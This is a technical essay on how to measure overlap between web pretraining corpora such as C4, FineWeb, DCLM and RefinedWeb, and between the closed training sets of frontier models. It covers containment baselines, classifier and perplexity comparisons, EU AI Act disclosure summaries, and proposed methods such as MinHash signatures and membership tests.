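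C(A, B) = pqN / pN = q

The expected share of A that also appears in B depends only on how much of the pool B keeps. If B keeps 11% of the pool, it should contain about 11% of A, whether A kept half the pool or a thousandth of it. Likewise, the expected share of B that appears in A is p, the fraction of the pool that A keeps.

Su and colleagues ran two quality classifiers on the same Common Crawl snapshot from 2021. The classifier behind FineWeb-Edu identifies educational text. DCLM's classifier was trained on instruction data and popular answers from a Reddit forum that explains things in simple terms. The first selected about 5.2 million documents and the second 7.3 million, with 1.15 million in both sets.

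Across 13 snapshots, the FineWeb-Edu classifier picked about 8% of the text and DCLM's picked 11%. If the picks were independent, 11% of the FineWeb-Edu picks would also be DCLM picks, but the actual share was 22%. Similarly, 16% of the DCLM picks were also FineWeb-Edu picks, compared with 8% expected by chance. The overlap was about twice what would be expected by chance, but most of the text picked by each classifier was not picked by the other.

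The 8% and 11% are shares of tokens from 13 snapshots, while the overlap is a count of documents in one snapshot. This difference is probably harmless, since both rates imply a pool of about 65 million documents. Because both classifiers scored the same extracted texts, the example also avoids the matching errors possible in any comparison of finished corpora. However, it measures the overlap between the classifiers' selections, not between FineWeb-Edu and DCLM as released.

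In general, independence is a bad assumption for web corpora. Let a be 1 if team A keeps a document and 0 if it doesn't, and define b in the same way for team B. Then

C(A, B) = q + Cov(a, b) / p

The covariance is positive when the teams tend to keep the same documents and negative when they tend to keep different ones. Alrashed and Orabona assume that every pipeline favours better text, which by itself would push the overlap above q. Their results only weakly support this assumption. In Arabic, models trained on text found in at least two corpora scored 0.161, compared with 0.153 for those trained on the whole deduplicated collection. The two scores were nearly equal in Turkish, and in Hindi the models trained on the shared text scored slightly lower.

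Shared filters have a more obvious effect. Li and colleagues adopted RefinedWeb's rule-based filters for DCLM, and Penedo and colleagues used part of the same setup for FineWeb. If two teams apply an identical filter that passes 10% of the pool, and each keeps a random half of the result, each ends up with 5% of the pool. The simple baseline then predicts an overlap of 5%, but the actual overlap would be 50%. The baseline would predict this correctly if it used the filtered text as the pool.

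The pools can also differ, and if only a fraction v of A's pages was available to team B, the expected containment falls to vq. This matters for C4, which comes from one snapshot, although the results for 2013-48 suggest that v can be high even when two teams use different snapshots.

Repeated captures push in the opposite direction. If a text has m copies in the pool and team B keeps each copy independently with probability q, the chance that B has at least one is

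1 − (1 − q)^m

If each copy of a page has a q = 8% chance of passing the filter, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of five copies passes is 34%. With real filters, the results for different copies aren't independent, because a page that passes once will usually pass again, so the true value should be between 8% and 34%.

These baselines give another reason to doubt the 13% that Zyda-2 implies for DCLM. FineWeb's snapshots hold about 4 trillion tokens of distinct text after basic filtering, and FineWeb-Edu-score-2 has about 1.1 trillion, or roughly 27%. If DCLM's team had chosen from the same text at random, about 27% of DCLM should also be in FineWeb-Edu-score-2. The share should be even higher because the two teams' classifiers tend to agree. This estimate is crude, since the teams used somewhat different snapshots and the counts of distinct text come from different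 methods. But the measured overlap is only half of what random selection would give, and it is more likely that the matching missed copies than that the teams tended to choose different pages.

Copies also raise the overlap between random samples of a single corpus. If each text in FineWeb had five copies, the overlap between two samples of 28 billion tokens would rise from the earlier estimate of 0.2% to about 0.9%. For FineWeb-Edu, which is smaller and more repetitive, the same calculation gives about 13% instead of 2%. Both figures would be higher if some texts had more copies than others, because a random sample is more likely to include the most-copied texts.

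## How similar the corpora are apart from shared documents

Document overlap alone is a poor measure of how similar two training sets are. The random samples of FineWeb, for example, share almost no documents, but a model can learn the same things from each.

In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) drew five random samples of 8.5 billion tokens from each of C4, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, then trained a model of about 400 million parameters on each sample. Two samples from the same corpus probably share only a few percent of their text. On ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions, the C4 models scored 45% to 47%, the DCLM models 50% to 52% and the FineWeb-Edu models 56% to 57%. Scores differed by about two points at most between samples of the same corpus, and by about ten points between C4 and FineWeb-Edu. On HellaSwag, all 15 models scored between 31.4%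 and 32.4%, so the choice of corpus hardly affected the score on that test.

One corpus can also be contained entirely in another and still be noticeably different training data. Kim and colleagues ranked the documents in DCLM by how far each one moved the corpus's word frequencies towards those of seven benchmark tests, and kept the top 20%. Every document in this selection is also in DCLM, so its containment in DCLM is 100%. Models trained on 70 billion tokens from the selection averaged 62.5% on the seven tests, compared with 58.9% for models trained on 70 billion tokens from all of DCLM.

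### Word frequencies

The simplest way to compare two corpora without matching documents is to count words. Let P(w) and Q(w) be the share of all words in corpora A and B that are the word w, and let M(w) be the average of the two. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, in the form that *Generalized Word Shift Graphs* (2020) describes, is

JSD(A, B) = ½ Σ P(w) log₂[P(w)/M(w)] + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂[Q(w)/M(w)]

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 if both corpora use every word equally often and 1 if they have no words in common. Its square root is the Jensen-Shannon distance. In a language with only two words, if corpus A uses the first word 60% of the time and corpus B uses it 40% of the time, the divergence is about 0.03.

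Kim and colleagues calculated the divergence between four corpora, using samples of 8.5 billion tokens, or 1.27 billion for OpenWebText. The diagonal of the table shows the divergence between two separate halves of the same corpus.

| | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM | C4 | OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FineWeb-Edu** | 0.0002 | 0.0506 | 0.0447 | 0.0557 |
| **DCLM** | | 0.0003 | 0.0325 | 0.0228 |
| **C4** | | | 0.0002 | 0.0380 |
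| **OpenWebText** | | | | 0.0015 |

Two halves of C4 have almost identical word frequencies even though they contain different documents. The divergence between C4 and DCLM is about 160 times larger, so it can't be sampling noise. FineWeb-Edu is the most distinctive of the four, which makes sense for a corpus that keeps only educational pages. All the divergences are much closer to 0 than to 1. Common words such as "the" and "of" make up a large part of any English text, and these corpora are all mostly English.

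Word frequencies don't capture word order. A copy of C4 with all its words shuffled would have zero divergence from the original, but a model could not learn grammar from it. Kim and colleagues measured how well a corpus's word frequencies fit a test. In one comparison, this measure ranked C4, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu in the same order as the scores of models trained on them, on all nine tests. But it failed on BLiMP, a test of grammar. DCLM's word frequencies fit BLiMP best, yet the DCLM model scored 61%, while the C4 and FineWeb-Edu models scored about 81%. A low divergence between two corpora is therefore weak evidence that models trained on them would learn the same grammatical mechanisms, such as one for subject-verb agreement.

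### Telling corpora apart with a classifier

A trained classifier can use word order, layout and subject matter as well as vocabulary. Mansour and Heckel took a language model with 160 million parameters and replaced its last layer with one that predicts which corpus a text came from. They trained it on 160 million tokens from each corpus and tested it on 8,192 unseen texts from each.

This method gave the 74.8% accuracy for C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb. With two more corpora added, RedPajama-V2 (newer and larger than RedPajama) and the Common Crawl part of Dolma, accuracy was 60.7%, compared with 20% for guessing among the five corpora. Two machine learning researchers also tried the task with C4 and FineWeb. After studying examples from both, they labelled 50 new texts from each and averaged 63% accuracy, while the classifier reached 88%.

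These percentages depend on the classifier and on how much text it gets, so 74.8% is not a fixed measure of how different the corpora are. With half as much training data, the 160-million-parameter model scored 73% on C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb, while a classifier built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 82%. Joining several texts from the same corpus into passages of 2,048 tokens raised the smaller model's accuracy to 95%, because small differences between corpora are easier to detect in longer passages.

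Mansour and Heckel also tested what the classifier relies on, using C4 and FineWeb:

| Version of the texts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.4% |
| Rewritten sentence by sentence, keeping the format | 83.2% |
| Rewritten freely | 79.5% |
| Original wording, with line breaks, list markers and extra spaces removed | 72.4% |
| Rewritten with as little formatting as possible | 66.0% |
| Word counts only, using a simpler classifier | 63.5% |

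Guessing would give 50%, so removing the formatting cuts the classifier's advantage by about 40%. Changing the wording has a smaller effect. The 66.0% is harder to interpret because the rewriting model, GPT-4o-mini, also shortened the average FineWeb text from 621 tokens to 489, and short texts are harder to classify. Still, 66.0% is well above chance, so the two corpora probably differ somewhat in subject matter too.

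Text extraction seems to explain much of the difference between corpora. The next table shows the accuracies for pairs of corpora alongside the extraction methods their developers used.

| Pair | Text extraction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| C4 and Dolma | WET for both | 69.4% |
| FineWeb and RefinedWeb | trafilatura for both | 75.5% |
| FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu | trafilatura for both | 78.1% |
| Dolma and FineWeb | WET, trafilatura | 82.7% |
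| RefinedWeb and FineWeb-Edu | trafilatura for both | 84.7% |
| C4 and FineWeb | WET, trafilatura | 87.4% |
| Dolma and RefinedWeb | WET, trafilatura | 88.3% |
| C4 and RefinedWeb | WET, trafilatura | 90.7% |
| DCLM and RefinedWeb | resiliparse, trafilatura | 99.0% |

Among C4, Dolma, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, the classifier is least accurate on the two pairs that share an extraction method. Differences in extraction can't be the only reason corpora are distinguishable, because the classifier still separates FineWeb from FineWeb-Edu 78% of the time, even though they contain the same extracted text.

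That pair also shows why high accuracy isn't evidence of low overlap. FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb with about 6% of its documents, going by token counts and average document lengths. A classifier that labeled exactly the texts that pass the educational filter as FineWeb-Edu would be wrong only about the 6% of FineWeb texts that also pass. Its overall accuracy would be 97%, even though FineWeb contains all of FineWeb-Edu.

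A classifier can distinguish two corpora with high accuracy even when they contain the same pages, if their text was extracted differently. If one team ran trafilatura on a million pages and another ran resiliparse on the same million, a classifier could probably separate the results by their line breaks. We therefore can't infer how many pages DCLM and RefinedWeb share from the 99.0% accuracy for that pair. Researchers could check the effect of extraction by running both programs on one set of pages and testing the classifier on the results. If it still scored close to 99%, the result for the real corpora would be almost no evidence about their content.

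Low accuracy doesn't prove overlap either, since two random halves of one corpus would give about 50% with no shared documents. Mansour and Heckel point out a related weakness. If two datasets draw on the same sources in different proportions, the classifier will assign texts to whichever dataset has more of that source, and it will often be wrong. (They also use classifiers to estimate a model's data mixture from the text it generates.)

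### Predicting one corpus after training on another

A more direct test is to train a model on one corpus and measure how well it predicts text from another. The usual measure is perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. For each of seven corpora, Mansour and Heckel trained a 160-million-parameter model on 3.2 billion tokens. They trained an eighth model on 3.2 billion tokens drawn equally from all seven, then tested every model on 1,000 unseen texts from each corpus. Some of their results are below.

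| Test text | Trained on C4 | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on RefinedWeb | Trained on DCLM | Trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 30.5 | 34.2 | 34.2 | 41.2 | 32.8 |
| FineWeb | 39.2 | 34.4 | 35.2 | 41.4 | 34.8 |
| RefinedWeb | 46.1 | 38.9 | 35.1 | 46.2 | 37.4 |
| DCLM | 54.8 | 53.1 | 45.4 | 32.3 | 33.4 |

The numbers are only comparable within a row, because some text is easier to predict than other text. The model trained on FineWeb, for instance, has a perplexity of 34.4 on FineWeb but 28.9 on FineWeb-Edu. Within a row, the cost of having trained on the wrong corpus, in bits per token, is

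extra loss = log₂(perplexity of the other model / perplexity of the model trained on that corpus)

On FineWeb text, the RefinedWeb model has a perplexity of 35.2, compared with 34.4 for the FineWeb model, which is an extra loss of only 0.03 bits per token. The C4 model's perplexity is 39.2, an extra 0.19 bits. So training on RefinedWeb is nearly as good as training on FineWeb for predicting FineWeb text, although the classifier can tell the two corpora apart three-quarters of the time.

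Like containment, this measure depends on the order of the two corpora. On RefinedWeb text, the FineWeb model's perplexity is 38.9 and the RefinedWeb model's is 35.1, a difference of 0.15 bits. Training on RefinedWeb therefore prepares a model for FineWeb better than the reverse, possibly because RefinedWeb covers some kinds of page that FineWeb's filters removed.

The largest gaps involve DCLM. On DCLM text, the FineWeb model has a perplexity of 53.1 and the DCLM model 32.3, a difference of 0.72 bits per token. But the mixture model gets 33.4, only 0.05 bits per token worse than the DCLM model, even though just one-seventh of its training text, or about 460 million tokens, came from DCLM. Whatever makes DCLM hard for the FineWeb model to predict must therefore be fairly easy to learn. DCLM's unusual line breaks would be easy to learn, so I expect much of the 0.72 bits to come from formatting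 rather than content.

Mansour and Heckel take the gaps as a sign that models trained on one corpus can generalise poorly to others. This is true of perplexity, but their models are very small and were trained on little text. Two models with similar perplexity could also make their predictions through different mechanisms.

### Topics and formats

Line breaks should hardly affect a comparison of the corpora by subject. Mansour and Heckel had GPT-4o-mini assign texts from the seven corpora to 13 subject categories. C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb had similar proportions of each category. Dolma, RedPajama-V2, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu had much less advertising than those three, and FineWeb-Edu had many texts on science and education.

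In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) classified web pages into 24 topics, such as health or history, and 24 formats, such as tutorials or question-and-answer forums. They used a large Llama model to label a sample of pages, then trained two small classifiers on those labels to sort a Common Crawl corpus of 200 billion tokens. Topic and format were almost independent. Their normalised mutual information, which is 0 for unrelated labels and 1 for labels that determine each other, was about 0.10. Two corpora with the same mix of topics could therefore have very different proportions of forum threads and academic papers.

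These proportions have a large effect on the trained model. Wettig and colleagues applied the FineWeb-Edu quality filter to their corpus, which raised the average score on nine tests from 51.6% to 54.2%. The filter also changes the mix of topics and formats. When they copied that mix without using the filter's scores to choose documents, they kept up to 84% of the improvement. On these tests, the proportions mattered more than the filter's choice of individual pages.

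The same experiment with DCLM's quality filter gave considerably worse results, so the filter must select for something that topic and format don't capture. A match in topics and formats is good evidence that two corpora are similar in some respects, but it doesn't prove they would train equivalent models.

### Web domains

Researchers can also compare corpora by the sites their pages come from, without matching any text. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) found 10,136,147 web domains common to C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma.

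| Corpus | Web domains | Share found in all three |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 15,928,138 | 64% |
| RefinedWeb | 33,210,738 | 31% |
| Dolma | 45,246,789 | 22% |

Each percentage is the number of common domains divided by a corpus's total. RefinedWeb and Dolma therefore each contain at least 64% of C4's domains. C4 contains between 31% and 48% of RefinedWeb's domains. The upper limit is 48% because C4 has less than half as many domains as RefinedWeb.

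Counting shared domains is a loose measure, since a domain counts as shared if each corpus has even one page from it. It also gives small sites nearly all the weight. In their 200-billion-token corpus, Wettig and colleagues found 18,500 domains with more than 1,000 documents and 14.7 million with fewer. According to Longpre and colleagues, news sites, encyclopedias and social media are prominent among the largest domains, while blogs, shops and organisations' sites are more common among the many smaller ones.

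Longpre and colleagues took the 2,000 domains with the most tokens in each of the three corpora. Together the lists contained about 3,950 different domains, out of a possible range from 2,000 if the lists were identical to 6,000 if they had nothing in common. About 2,050 of the 6,000 entries were therefore repeats. A domain on two lists accounts for one repeat and a domain on all three accounts for two, so at most about 1,025 domains can be on all three. By the same arithmetic, any two of the lists share between about 34% and 51% of their domains on average.

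Some of the differences are deliberate. As *Dated Data* (2024) explains, RefinedWeb leaves out wikipedia.org because its developers intended it to be combined with other high-quality sources. A model trained on RefinedWeb may also be trained on a separate copy of Wikipedia, so comparing web corpora alone can understate how much training data two models share.

Differences may also grow as more sites block crawlers. By April 2024, sites supplying 13.3% of the tokens in C4's 2,000 largest domains had barred Common Crawl's crawler entirely, and those supplying 25.9% had barred OpenAI's. Corpora built from newer Common Crawl snapshots could therefore lack some major sources that C4 has. A developer that runs its own crawler and respects these blocks would miss a different set of sources.

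Two corpora can share a domain but contain different pages from it. Elazar and colleagues found that patents.google.com is the largest domain in C4 by tokens, and Soldaini and colleagues report the same for Dolma. C4 and Dolma could contain entirely different patents, in which case a search for shared documents would find no overlap among them. But patents follow strict conventions of layout and phrasing, so a model trained on either corpus would still get plenty of practice at predicting the same stock legal phrases.

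## What can be learned about closed training data

Outsiders can't download the corpora used to train GPT, Claude, Gemini or most open-weight models, so they can only estimate how much text these models share from what the developers disclose and what they can infer from the models' behaviour.

### What developers disclose about web data

| Model | Common Crawl named? | Own crawler | Snapshots named? | Filters described | Text tokens |
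|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | GPTBot | No | Quality, duplicates, safety | Over 10 trillion |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes | ClaudeBot | No | Illegal content | Over 10 trillion |
| Gemini 3 Pro family | No | Link to a list of Google's crawlers | No | Quality, duplicates, safety | Over 10 trillion |
| Gemma 4 | No | Link to the same list | No | Quality, duplicates, safety | No exact figure |
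| DeepSeek V4 | No | None named | No | Personal information | Over 32 trillion |

No developer in the table gives a filter's threshold or the share of pages it removed. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) has one sentence on Common Crawl: "The training data for GPT-6 Astra includes text from Common Crawl." OpenAI used the same sentence for GPT-5.2, changing only the model's name. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, also names Common Crawl and mentions unnamed datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) names no dataset for the Gemini 3 Pro family, and Google uses nearly the same text for Gemma 4.

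DeepSeek (2026) divides V4's pretraining data into "public data" from the internet and "licensed data" from other companies. DeepSeek gives the token count on the model's Hugging Face page, without a breakdown. Maynard's *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency* reports that Meta put Muse Spark, the successor to Llama 4, in the "more than 10 trillion" band, and that Google did the same with Gemini 3 Pro. *GPAI Training Transparency*, run by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, tracks these training-data summaries. It lists no Qwen model, either among the summaries it found or among those it considers missing.

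Some developers used to disclose more. Meta named the sources of the first LLaMA's training data, which let outsiders reproduce it as RedPajama. DeepSeek said V3 used only "plain web pages and e-books", which was already vague, and Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gave the company 0 for disclosing how it acquires data.

The proprietary crawls are even harder to compare than the Common Crawl text. Anthropic says ClaudeBot's crawl ran from March 2024 to July 2026. OpenAI gives dates of about March 2013 to May 2026 for its own crawl, although the company was founded in December 2015. The 2013 date may refer to when the pages were published rather than when they were crawled, or someone else may have collected the oldest material. A popular page that both crawlers could reach in 2025 is probably in both collections, but neither company publishes a list of crawled pages that would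 confirm this.

OpenAI and Anthropic may also have different versions of Common Crawl. OpenAI says that when it uses public web datasets, it takes steps to apply the instructions sites give its crawler, GPTBot. Longpre and colleagues found many large sites that bar GPTBot. If OpenAI removed those sites from its copy of Common Crawl and Anthropic kept them, the two copies would differ most on some of the archive's largest sources.

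Part of each corpus doesn't come from the web. Anthropic lists physical texts it acquired, and OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate some of its training data. The total of more than 10 trillion text tokens therefore doesn't measure how much web text either model learned from.

### What the law requires

Most of these documents exist because of the EU's AI Act. Article 53(1)(d) requires anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form. For text, the developer picks one of three size bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Every frontier developer is likely to pick the top band, which Maynard considers already saturated. Maynard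 also notes that every provider reports using public datasets.

In the template, a developer names and links to each "large" public dataset, meaning one that supplies over 3% of all the public-dataset text after filtering. A developer that used only part of a dataset also describes its general approach to choosing that part. Developers don't have to report their own filtered version of Common Crawl as a separate dataset or give the exact mix of sources.

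Under the Commission's template, companies should give more detail about proprietary crawls. Large companies should list the top 10% of crawled domains, ranked by how much content came from each. For a crawl with as many domains as C4, that would be about 1.6 million domains. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google instead describe kinds of site, such as patent repositories, mathematics sites and government websites. They have something of an excuse, because the Commission's notice describes the list in one place as a "summarised narrative", but the template's instructions specify domain names.

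Providers were slow to publish summaries of their training data. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticized OpenAI, Google and Mistral for releasing major models without meaningful summaries. Earlier in 2026, ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* counted only four providers that had published any. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Accountability Lab has since found 80 summaries, but it also lists 46 models that appear to need a summary but lack one, including OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS.

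The AI Accountability Lab grades public summaries of training content for transparency and usefulness, using the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). The summary for GPT-6 Astra gets C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, while those for Claude Opus 5 and Muse Spark get C and D+. The lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) scores Anthropic's account of its public data sources at 18 out of 100 for completeness. The best grades go mostly to developers of open models, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, which makes Apertus.

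None of the summaries in the table would support an estimate of overlap. They omit which pages, snapshots and domains the developers used, and how many tokens came from Common Crawl. Even a complete domain list would help only a little. It could rule out some overlap between two proprietary crawls, but a shared domain wouldn't show that they share text, because two crawlers can collect different pages from the same domain.

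The rule also doesn't yet apply to the models that interpretability researchers have already compared. Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. These include Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and Qwen3, three of the four model families in *SharedSAE*.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must name the datasets' sources or owners and give the number of data points, which can be a general range. The law doesn't require web addresses or anything else that would identify individual documents.

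The EU notice recommends that providers tell parties with a legitimate interest, on request, whether they trained on protected content from a particular domain. This could be more useful to researchers than the summaries, because a researcher could ask two developers about the same random sample of domains and estimate how many domains both used. But answering is voluntary and the provision is mainly meant for rightsholders, so a developer could refuse.

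### What follows if two developers both used Common Crawl

Suppose developer A keeps a fraction p of the distinct documents in Common Crawl and developer B keeps a fraction q. If p + q is greater than 1, they must have some documents in common, because there aren't enough to go round. The share of A's documents that B also has is therefore limited by

max(0, (p + q − 1)/p) ≤ C(A, B) ≤ min(1, q/p)

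If each developer keeps 10%, as the DCLM team did with its reproduction of RefinedWeb, the formula allows an overlap of anywhere from 0% to 100%. The overlap might be near 0% if one developer prefers forums and the other encyclopedias, or 100% if both run the same filter with the same settings. If both chose at random, it would be about 10%. In the experiment by Su and colleagues, two quality classifiers agreed about twice as often as chance, so 20% would be a more realistic guess than either extreme, but still only a guess, because closed developers don't publish their filters.

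The range of possible overlap narrows quickly when both developers keep most of the same pool of text. FineWeb's snapshots hold about 4 trillion tokens of distinct text after basic filtering. Two developers who each kept 3 trillion of those tokens would share at least 2 trillion, or 67% of what each kept. Some frontier developers may well keep this much, since they train on over 10 trillion tokens. But their totals also include code, other languages, synthetic text and repeated copies, so the published sizes don't guarantee any overlap.

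The range of possible overlap is just as wide when developers run their own crawls. Developer B's crawler could have fetched the same pages that developer A took from Common Crawl, so B could share nearly all of A's web text without ever using the archive. Google's summaries don't mention Common Crawl, but this isn't evidence that Gemma's corpus has little in common with Claude's.

### Estimating the mixture from text the model generates

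Researchers can try to narrow this range by studying the models. Mansour and Heckel tested whether a model's output reveals which corpora it trained on. They used three models, each trained mainly on RefinedWeb, DCLM-Baseline or FineWeb-Edu, and generated 8,192 texts from each, supplying only a single opening token. A classifier trained on the original corpora identified the right one for 89.2% of the generated texts, compared with 89.8% for real text from those corpora, so the models had evidently learned the features that distinguish their corpora.

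Mansour and Heckel estimated a model's training mixture by running a classifier on many texts the model generated and counting how many were assigned to each source. They tested this on two models of 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 330 billion tokens of SlimPajama in known proportions. One model was trained on books, GitHub, Common Crawl and Wikipedia, and the other on those four sources plus C4, arXiv and Stack Exchange. Estimates from 2,048 generated texts per model were close to the true proportions for most sources. When all seven sources were options for the first model's texts, the classifier correctly assigned almost none to arXiv or Stack Exchange.

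However, the classifier mistook some Common Crawl text for C4, even in output from the model that had never trained on C4. Telling these two sources apart matters most for measuring overlap between web corpora. Sampling error can't explain the mistakes, because with 2,048 texts, an estimated share of 20% has a 95% interval of only about ±1.7 percentage points.

The classifier assigns every text to one of the sources it was trained on. If a language model was trained on pages crawled by GPTBot, the classifier would attribute them to whichever open corpus they resemble. Even a perfect estimate of the mixture wouldn't show which documents the model was trained on, since two models with the same mixture could have used different random samples of FineWeb.

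The method also needs a base model, which hasn't yet been trained to follow instructions. An assistant tends to answer a single token with something like "Hello, how can I help you?" Researchers could try the method on the available base versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't release base versions of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.

For assistants, Mansour and Heckel instead compared the models' answers to the same prompts, from the public dataset OpenHermes-2.5. A small classifier could distinguish most pairs of assistants but was wrong 48.7% of the time on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, almost the same as guessing. A much stronger classifier was still wrong 30% of the time on this pair. The two models' answers were easier to tell apart on prompts from two other datasets. Mansour and Heckel suggest that DeepSeek may have trained V3 on GPT-4o's answers to OpenHermes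 prompts.

Training one model on another's answers can make the two harder to tell apart. In one experiment, a classifier's accuracy in distinguishing a Qwen model from GPT-4o fell from 97.4% to 79.8% after the Qwen model was trained on GPT-4o's answers to 30,000 OpenHermes prompts. This doesn't prove that DeepSeek was trained the same way, but it shows another way for two models to share training text, which a comparison of their web pages would miss.

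### Inferring proportions from a tokenizer

To build a byte-pair encoding tokenizer, a common type, a developer starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token. Most open-weight models come with an ordered list of these merges. Each entry shows that the merged pair was at least as frequent as every other pair at that point.

Suppose the tokenizer's training text was a mixture of several sources, with unknown shares α₁, α₂ and so on that add up to 1. A researcher takes a sample of each source, applies the first t − 1 merges, and measures the frequency fᵢ(x) of each pair x in source i. If the developer's next merge was the pair m, then for every other pair x

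Σ αᵢ fᵢ(m) ≥ Σ αᵢ fᵢ(x)

For example, suppose "t" followed by "h" makes up 3% of pairs in English prose and 0.5% in computer code, while two spaces in a row make up 0.1% in prose and 8% in code. Code was then at least 28% of the mixture if the merge list has the two spaces first, and at most 28% if it has "th" first. A real list has many thousands of merges, and a linear program can find the mixture shares that fit them best. Researchers can test the method by building tokenizers from known mixtures and checking whether it recovers the proportions.

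Inferring a data mixture from a tokenizer works best on sources with very different spelling or punctuation, such as separate languages or prose and code. C4 and RefinedWeb are both mostly English web pages, so their pair frequencies should be close, and small sampling errors could easily hide any real difference. The tokenizer may also be a poor guide to the model's own training data, because developers often build a tokenizer from a smaller sample with different proportions or reuse one from an earlier model. As evidence of overlap, the method could show at most that two corpora have similar amounts of, say, German or Python.

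### Testing whether a model saw a particular text

Researchers use membership tests to infer whether a given text was in a model's training data. The tests usually rely on a model's tendency to predict text from its training data better than similar text from elsewhere. Common phrases are easy to predict whether or not a model trained on the text, so researchers need a baseline, such as the score a different model gives the same text. They can validate a test on models with published training data, where they can check its answers.

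In principle, a researcher could estimate overlap by running the test on a random sample of FineWeb documents. Let q be the true share of the sample that the model trained on, t the rate at which the test correctly detects such documents, and f its false-positive rate. The share of positive results, s, is then

s = q·t + (1 − q)·f, so q = (s − f)/(t − f)

If the test's true-positive rate t is 60%, its false-positive rate f is 10%, and a quarter of the documents test positive, the estimated share of documents in the training data is 30%. The estimate rises to 36% if f is really 5%, and falls to 22% if f is 15%. The researcher would have measured t and f on a small open model, and they could be quite different for a large closed one.

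Near-duplicates make the result harder to interpret, since a model may score a page highly after seeing only a copy or a long quotation of it. This is less of a problem when judging whether two models learned from the same text than in a copyright case, where the exact source matters. If both models are closed, the tests on each will tend to give false positives on the same easy pages, so the number of pages that test positive for both will exaggerate the overlap.

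Another approach is to get the model to reproduce training text word for word. Reproducing a long, distinctive passage is strong evidence that the model saw it, but the model won't reproduce most of its training text. This method can therefore show that two models share some text, but not how much.

### Which disclosure would narrow the range most

Researchers would learn more from a single file published by each developer than from any of these methods. The table compares four options for this file, based on a corpus of about 3 billion documents, the size of DCLM-Baseline, whose text takes up 16.7 TB. The file sizes assume 80 bytes per address, 16 bytes per document hash and 128 four-byte numbers per MinHash signature.

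| File | Approximate size | Overlap it would find | Overlap it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of web addresses | 240 GB | The same page, even if each team extracted it differently | Copies at other addresses |
| Hash of each document | 50 GB | Identical text | Text that differs by even one character |
| MinHash signatures | 1.5 TB | Near-duplicates, whatever their address | Short passages, and pages with very different amounts of boilerplate |
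| Bloom filter of passages | 0.5 TB | Shared passages, when tested against a corpus with available text | Most overlap between two closed corpora |

Document hashes would help least. Exact matching found less than 0.5% of C4 in OSCAR, so a similar result for OpenAI and Anthropic would tell us little about how much text their corpora share. Marone and Van Durme's Bloom filter would work well for checking FineWeb against a closed corpus. But it stores text in consecutive 50-character blocks, so an extra menu at the top of a page shifts all the later blocks. Two developers' filters could therefore have almost no blocks in common from an article that both corpora contain.

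MinHash signatures would narrow the range most, because they work for proprietary crawls as well as Common Crawl and tolerate small differences in extraction. With the full signatures, researchers could choose their own similarity threshold instead of accepting the developer's. Developers would have to use the same n-gram length, text clean-up and hash functions, so someone would need to set a standard.

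A list of page addresses could be more useful for the Common Crawl part of the training data if it included the snapshot each page came from. Researchers could then retrieve the original HTML, extract all the text with the same program and compare it by any method. For a proprietary crawl, they would have to download the pages again, and many would have changed or disappeared, as Idahl and colleagues found with German university pages.

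Developers could also publish far fewer signatures by following a shared rule, such as publishing a signature only when its first number is divisible by 1,000. Two documents with a similarity of 0.9 have the same first number about 90% of the time, so if one is in the sample, its near-duplicate usually is too. Independent random samples would rarely include both copies of a page. The file for 3 billion documents would shrink to about 1.5 GB, and researchers could correct for the 10% or so of these pairs that the rule misses.

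Developers may already have most of what they need to measure how much their training text overlaps. OpenAI used MinHash to remove duplicates from GPT-3's training data, as Marone and Van Durme mention, but did not release the MinHash signatures. OpenAI still removes duplicates, according to its summary for GPT-6 Astra, but the summary does not describe the method.

### Why developers keep the data secret

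Developers usually keep training data closed because it is a trade secret. The European Commission accepted this reason in part, and designed its template to protect "the precise manner in which providers curate the data". The concern is reasonable. DataComp-LM (DCLM) showed that choosing better pages from the same archive can improve a model considerably, and a competitor with the full list of pages would benefit from that selection without doing the work.

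Developers also can't legally redistribute some of their data, and licensed datasets often come with confidentiality terms. The risk of copyright lawsuits is presumably another reason for not disclosing more, although the summaries don't include it. The EU wants disclosure partly so that rightsholders can enforce their rights, and a detailed list of pages would make it easier for them to sue.

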